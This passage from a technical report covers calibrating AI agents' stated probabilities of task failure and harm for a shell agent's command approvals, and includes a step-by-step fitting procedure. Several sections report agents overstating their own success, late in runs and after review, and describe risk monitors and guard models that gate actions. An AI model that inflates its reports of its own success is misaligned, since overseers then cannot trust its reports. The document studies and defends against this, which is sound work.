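This test can miss errors that cancel, such as overconfidence on high scores and underconfidence on low ones. Khan and Misri used a simulation to check the ECE itself. They drew each outcome at random 300 times, with a probability equal to the model's confidence, so that the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. A real ECE above 95% of the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration. For their group of 25 answers, the 95% limit was about 0.20, so the measured ECE of 0.154 could have arisen by chance.

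A change of model version, prompt, scale or parser justifies collecting new labels and refitting the map before relying on it. Khan and Misri also recommend refitting after any change in the source of the inputs. For gradual drift, it makes sense to refit when the map fails a test on fresh labels, since refitting after every small fluctuation would only add noise.

A full refit isn't always necessary. If the questions have become harder but the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before, only the overall accuracy has changed. Every corrected probability then needs the same adjustment to its odds:

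new odds = old odds × [new accuracy / (1 − new accuracy)] / [old accuracy / (1 − old accuracy)].

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.375, and a corrected confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.77. Only the new accuracy has to be estimated, and 100 labels give it with a standard error of 0.05. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a recalibration method trained to adapt to a new subset of data using a few unlabelled examples.

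Once the distribution changes, the bound that certifies a threshold no longer applies, and the user needs a new labelled sample to compute another.

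## Fitting a map to an agent's estimates of failure and harm

Most of the results so far concern questions with known answers, so anyone with the answer key can label a reply in seconds. An agent estimates what an action will do, and the outcome may appear weeks later, or never if someone stops the action. The formulas for the maps stay the same, but labeling the outcomes correctly becomes the main difficulty.

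### Defining the event

When the shell agent gives a 5% chance that a command "will go wrong", it could mean that the command will return an error, that the whole task will fail, or that somebody will lose data. These events happen at different rates, and one can happen without the others. For example, a command can delete the wrong folder without returning an error, and a command that does return an error usually harms nobody.

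Risk grades often mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it is. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives evaluators a scale from 3 (certainly no risk) to 0 (a severe outcome is likely). A likely mild outcome and a possible severe one both get a 1. No map can turn that 1 into a probability, because the same grade covers frequent small losses and occasional large ones.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability p that an action is wrong separately from its consequence c, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies them to get the expected loss. Only p needs a recalibration map. If a web search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences of 0.05 and 0.90, the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.18.

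In the simulation, a gate that ranked actions by p alone left 14.8% of runs with a harmful side effect. Ranking by p × c cut this to 5.8% with the same amount of computation, but the gate sent more actions to a human. These figures depend on the simulator's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents would cause harm.

The label also has to cover commands that fail to run. According to the evaluator instructions in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), a risky call that failed to execute should usually count as harmless. That rule suits a label that records whether harm occurred. Such cases are better left out when estimating the probability of harm if a command runs, because a command blocked by a missing permission may run later.

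For the shell agent, the event could be "Within 30 days of this command running, someone needs a file that it deleted or overwrote and that the user had not asked to remove." The 30 days allow for losses that people may notice late. If they notice only 60% of losses in the first week, labels collected after a week miss 40% of the harms. The fit should therefore leave out every action less than 30 days old, including those already known to be harmful. Keeping only the harmful ones among these recent actions would make the estimated rate of harm too high.

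A probability for each step doesn't give a probability for the task. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, but 85.5% of the time if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. In their survey of uncertainty methods for agents, Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 steps were correct in 62% of runs. An estimate of task success therefore needs a map fitted to task outcomes.

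### Splitting the data by run

If a run of 30 steps fails, all 30 estimates of its success get the same label, so they provide only one outcome. For n estimates from runs of m steps each, where the labels within a run have correlation r, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Two hundred runs of 30 steps produce 6,000 estimates. For task success, r is 1, so these estimates are equivalent to 200 independent cases. If they concern harm from individual commands and r is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 1,540.

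A random split of the 6,000 estimates would put steps from the same run in both the calibration set and the test set, so the test would partly measure how well the map fits outcomes already used to fit it. Each run must go entirely into one set, and repeated attempts at the same task should also be kept together because they share the task's difficulty.

The confidence interval for a map's expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on whether the map is refitted for each resample. Lin and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to estimates from 300 runs, then resampled whole runs to measure the uncertainty in the map's ECE. The 95% interval was 0.018 to 0.076 when they kept the fitted values fixed, but 0.017 to 0.133 when they refitted the map each time.

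Long runs also contribute more steps to the fit than short ones. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, an agent completed 20.1% of its ALFWorld tasks, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to completed tasks, because failing runs lasted longer. A map fitted to all steps would give an average confidence of about 6%, far too low for a user who wants an estimate at the start of a task. That user should fit the map to estimates made at the start.

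### Estimates of task success become too high late in a run

Agents tend to be overconfident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares coding agents' estimates of their success with their true success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated their success before starting and after finishing, even with an adversarial review of the finished work.

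Lin and colleagues asked for an estimate at every step, so their results show how the error changes during a run. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require looking up several articles, with at most six steps per question. Two others had up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld task. The table shows the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
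|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates, but the direction is the same in all four rows. Runs still going at a late step are mostly failing, and the models don't lower their estimates enough to reflect this.

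Fitting one map to all steps can hide overconfidence at late steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, isotonic regression cut the ECE over all steps from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. The early and late errors had opposite signs, and a map whose only input is the stated number can't treat 80% at step one differently from 80% at step six. Platt scaling could make this distinction if the step number were added as a second input. The total length of the run should not be an input, because it is unknown until the run ends.

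The step number alone can predict better than the agent's estimate. On ALFWorld, a regression on the step number had Brier scores of 0.168 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.089 for Llama, compared with 0.196 and 0.098 for the stated estimates after isotonic regression. Llama's recalibrated ECE was below 0.001, but a constant equal to the base rate would have had the same Brier score, so the map had kept only the average. Llama's raw AUROC was 0.293, so higher estimates tended to accompany failure. The result was less clear on HotpotQA, where Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than the step number did.

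Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled runs improved calibration on HotpotQA in about three quarters of their resamples, and 200 runs almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking.

A late warning may also help little. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. Both models stated an average confidence of about 85% in that step. The agents often undid the damage, but at most one in ten of these runs succeeded.

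### Training the estimate against the outcome

Hathidara used reinforcement learning to improve the stated number itself. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B stated the probability c that it would complete the task and received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if it eventually succeeded and 0 if not. Some versions of the reward gave successes and failures equal weight, and all had an extra term to spread out the stated probabilities.

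On ALFWorld, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of the steps came from successful runs, so predicting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would also give a Brier score of 0.054. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out.

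The ranking also improved, and over the first three steps the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On TextWorld, a set of text games, the AUROC for these comparisons rose by 0.070 over the first three steps, but there was no clear improvement on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. A shell agent trained this way might identify jobs to hand to a person without being able to tell which of two deletions to stop.

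### Using the whole run as input

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, replace the single score with 48 features of the run, calculated from the log-probability of every token the agent writes. The features include the confidence at the first and last steps, how it changes between steps and how much it varies within a step. A logistic regression combines them, with a penalty that sets many of the slopes to zero.

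The table compares this method with the stated number and with the average token probability of the last step after temperature scaling. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.121, 0.196 | 0.454, 0.523 | 0.656, 0.531 |
| Last step, temperature | 0.071, 0.178 | 0.139, 0.258 | 0.436, 0.278 |
| 48 features, sparse regression | 0.068, 0.140 | 0.102, 0.213 | 0.031, 0.090 |

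The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is probably large because the agent was right on few of these questions and the regression has an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks. The features did add information on the other two sets, where the AUROC was about 0.1 higher than for the stated numbers.

Seven of the eight benchmarks in that study test factual knowledge or reasoning, although the agent could use tools. The eighth is GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks that need planning and tool use. A regression fitted to the other seven benchmarks had a better ECE on GAIA than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with APIs that return only text.

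### Moving a map to another agent

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested whether a map fitted on some agents can be reused for a new one. The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A separate model read each agent's actions and the tools' replies, and Platt scaling turned its scores into probabilities of success and of failure. Cao fitted everything on nine agents and applied it to the tenth, ending a run as soon as either probability reached 0.95.

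In the runs that ended early, the average probability was 0.019 too high for predicted successes and 0.106 too high for predicted failures. This was partly because some agents succeed more often than others. After Cao corrected for the new agent's true success rate, the errors fell to 0.017 and 0.042.

For most agents the remaining error was small, but for gpt-5-mini the predicted probability of success was still 0.142 too high. That error persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold. A check on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, was inconclusive because the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for gpt-5-mini. A user can't tell in advance whether a new agent will be an exception, so it makes sense to label some of its runs before relying on an existing map.

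### How little a log contains about rare harm

All these studies concern failure, which is common. If 1% of commands cause harm, a log of 500 commands contains about five harmful ones. A log with exactly five harmful commands is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

The number of harms limits the precision of a fit, however many harmless commands the data include. With k harms, the standard error of the log-odds of harm is roughly 1/√k.

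| Harms in the log | Commands needed at a 1% rate | 95% margin on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Factor of 2.4 either way |
| 25 | 2,500 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | Factor of 1.2 |

These margins apply to the overall rate. A Platt slope also depends on how the scores of harmful and harmless commands differ, and with five harmful commands, one unusual score can change the slope greatly.

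A guarantee needs still more data, and the amount depends on the formula. In the *CASEL* simulation, Zhang and colleagues certified a threshold only if

observed loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ limit,

where K is the number of thresholds tried, δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate and n is the number of accepted actions. They used one action per run, because the bound requires independent cases. With 20 thresholds and a δ of 0.1, certifying a limit of 1% would take about 26,500 accepted actions even if none caused any loss.

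That formula covers losses of any size between 0 and 1. If the label is either harm or no harm, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires only 528 accepted actions with no harm. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass that test about 59% of the time.

### Actions that someone blocked

A log records outcomes only for the commands that ran. If a reviewer blocked the most dangerous commands, their outcomes are missing, and the rest look safer than the full set the agent proposed.

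Suppose the agent gives each of 100 commands a 30% risk of harm, and 30 of them would cause harm. A reviewer looks at the disk and blocks 24 of the harmful commands and 7 of the harmless ones. Of the 69 commands that run, 6 cause harm, or 8.7%. A map fitted to the log of these 69 commands would lower 30% to about 9%. If the user then trusted the map and removed the reviewer, commands would cause harm more than three times as often as predicted.

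The bias is different if an automatic rule blocks every command with a score above 20%. The log is still a fair sample at each score below 20%, but it has no outcomes above that, so a Platt curve there is extrapolation. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to switch off any control that depends on the score, or to correct for its effect, but switching off the rule on a live machine would let dangerous commands run.

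A safer option is to run blocked commands in a disposable copy of the machine and record which files disappear. The main error comes from differences between the copy and the original. A copy without the Windows junctions would have made the September deletion of 48,218 files look harmless. Even an exact copy can't show whether anyone needs a deleted file, so a person who knows the project has to judge that.

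People or a second language model can also label commands without running them, but when harm is rare, even small error rates can badly distort the estimated harm rate. In the trajectory study, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label runs as successes or failures, and its labels agreed with those of human experts 90–95% of the time. Suppose a judge of harm catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 commands with a 1% harm rate, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, giving an apparent harm rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

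If both error rates are known, one can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the true false-alarm rate were 4%, the same flagged share would imply a harm rate of 2.2%. It is therefore better to have people check every flagged command and a random sample of the others.

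### Correcting for the base rate

Since real logs contain so few harms, it makes sense to fit the map on a test set in which half the commands are harmful. The corrected probabilities will then be far too high for ordinary use. The adjustment for a change in accuracy fixes this, with harm rates in place of accuracies. It multiplies the odds of each corrected probability by the odds of the harm rate in ordinary use and divides by the odds of the harm rate in the test set.

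Suppose the map gives a command a 0.90 probability of harm, which is odds of 9. The old rate of 50% has odds of 1, and the new rate of 1% has odds of 1/99. The command's new odds of harm are 9/99, or 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083.

| Probability on half-harmful data | Probability where 1% of actions are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

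In Platt scaling, the same correction subtracts ln(99), or 4.60, from the intercept.

The result depends heavily on the estimated harm rate. With five harms in 500 commands, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the 0.90 would become anything from 0.03 to 0.18.

The correction also assumes that harmful commands get the same distribution of scores in the test set as in real use, and that harmless commands do too. Test authors tend to write obvious disasters, such as deleting a home directory, and obviously safe commands, such as listing a folder. A score of 0.90 on such a test set means the score is nine times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones. If it is only three times as common in real use, because many real deletions look risky but are fine, the correct probability is 0.03 instead of 0.083. Cao's results show the same limit for task failure, where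 correcting the base rate left large errors for some agents.

### Direct evidence on harm probabilities

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the shell agent. Its monitor checks an agent's planned tool calls before any run. A logistic regression on nine features, such as whether a step deletes data or can't be undone, gives each plan a risk score. Platt scaling on 60 cases reduced the score's ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041), but the paper uses Platt scaling because it is more stable on so few cases.

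The plans came from nine templates, so the test cases closely resemble the calibration cases. The reported training, validation and test sets add up to 491 cases, but there were only 428, so some may have been used twice. Fixed rules did most of the detection, and changing the thresholds on the calibrated score did not affect which unsafe plans the monitor let through. On AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools, about half the plans it flagged were harmless. The low ECE is therefore weak evidence of calibration on real commands.

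Guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, have been studied more. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 data sets, using the renormalized token probability of the verdict as the confidence. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for models' replies (MD-Judge). Most of the models gave most of their verdicts more than 90% confidence. WildGuard was very good at detecting prompts written to evade safeguards, but its ECE on them was 0.349.

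Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on one small data set, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Averaged over the models, the ECE fell only from 0.211 to 0.205 on prompts and from 0.213 to 0.198 on replies. MD-Judge's ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145. On XSTest itself, Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094, so much of the difficulty seems to come from using a temperature fitted on one data set on another.

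They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard model an empty input, records the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe", and divides later probabilities by them. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six models but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. Both methods need logits.

A newer comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest among the guard models it covers. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying content, but their confidence was less reliable.

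A guard model's verdicts can have a low ECE even when its estimates of small risks are wrong by a large factor. If the model is 98% confident that each text in a group is safe and 96% of them are, the gap adds at most 0.02 to the ECE. But 4% of those texts are harmful, twice the 2% that the user expects.

None of these studies recalibrated a language model's stated probability that a command would cause harm and then checked it against what happened on real machines. The guard models judge text, and the *NEXUS* score comes from features of synthetic plans. The evidence that Platt scaling corrects stated numbers comes almost entirely from question answering, so applying it to estimates of harm is an extrapolation.

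### Fitting a map for the shell agent

The procedure proposed below needs only the text that an API returns. It combines the results above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write down the event with its deadline, such as the 30-day definition above. Record severity separately.

2. Fix the prompt. Show the command and a listing of the affected folders in the user's message, since models tend to be more confident in answers that appear as their own. Ask how many of 1,000 such commands would cause the event. A scale of whole percentages can't express risks between 0 and 1%, although the model may still prefer round numbers.

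3. Log the stated number for every proposed command, including those that someone blocks. Record the type of command, the step, run, task and model version, and whether the command ran.

4. Estimate the harm rate from a random sample of all proposed commands. Run the blocked ones in a copy of the machine. With 2,000 commands and a 1% rate, expect about 20 harms, which gives the odds to within a factor of about 1.6.

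5. Build a test set with about 200 harmful and 200 harmless commands. Take them from real proposals and past accidents where possible, and include harmless deletions that look dangerous. Have two people who can't see the stated numbers label each command.

6. Put half the runs in the calibration set and half in the test set, keeping all attempts at one task together.

7. Replace 0 in 1,000 with 0.5 and 1,000 with 999.5, convert the numbers to log-odds and fit Platt scaling with a slope of at least zero. Add an intercept for each type of command only if each type has enough harmful examples.

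8. Correct the intercept for the base rate. Suppose the fit gives a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.6, and the true harm rate is 1%. The new intercept is −5.20. A stated risk of 90% becomes 3.1%, and a stated 30% becomes 0.3%. The 1% limit for running a command without approval then corresponds to a stated risk of 68%.

9. Compare the map with a constant on the held-out runs, using log loss. If half the held-out commands are harmful, give each harmful one a weight of 0.02 and each harmless one a weight of 1.98, so that harm makes up 1% of the total. Calculate the AUROC for deletions separately, because a map that only distinguishes deletions from listings won't help to choose between two deletions.

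10. Run the map alongside the existing approvals before relying on it. Add up its probabilities for a random sample of new commands and compare the total with the number of harms. If it predicts 10 harms and 20 occur, the risks are too low.

11. Even if the map passes, keep requiring approval for deletions outside the project folder, take backups, and go on labelling a random sample of the commands that run without approval. A stated number can't reflect a junction that the agent never looked for.
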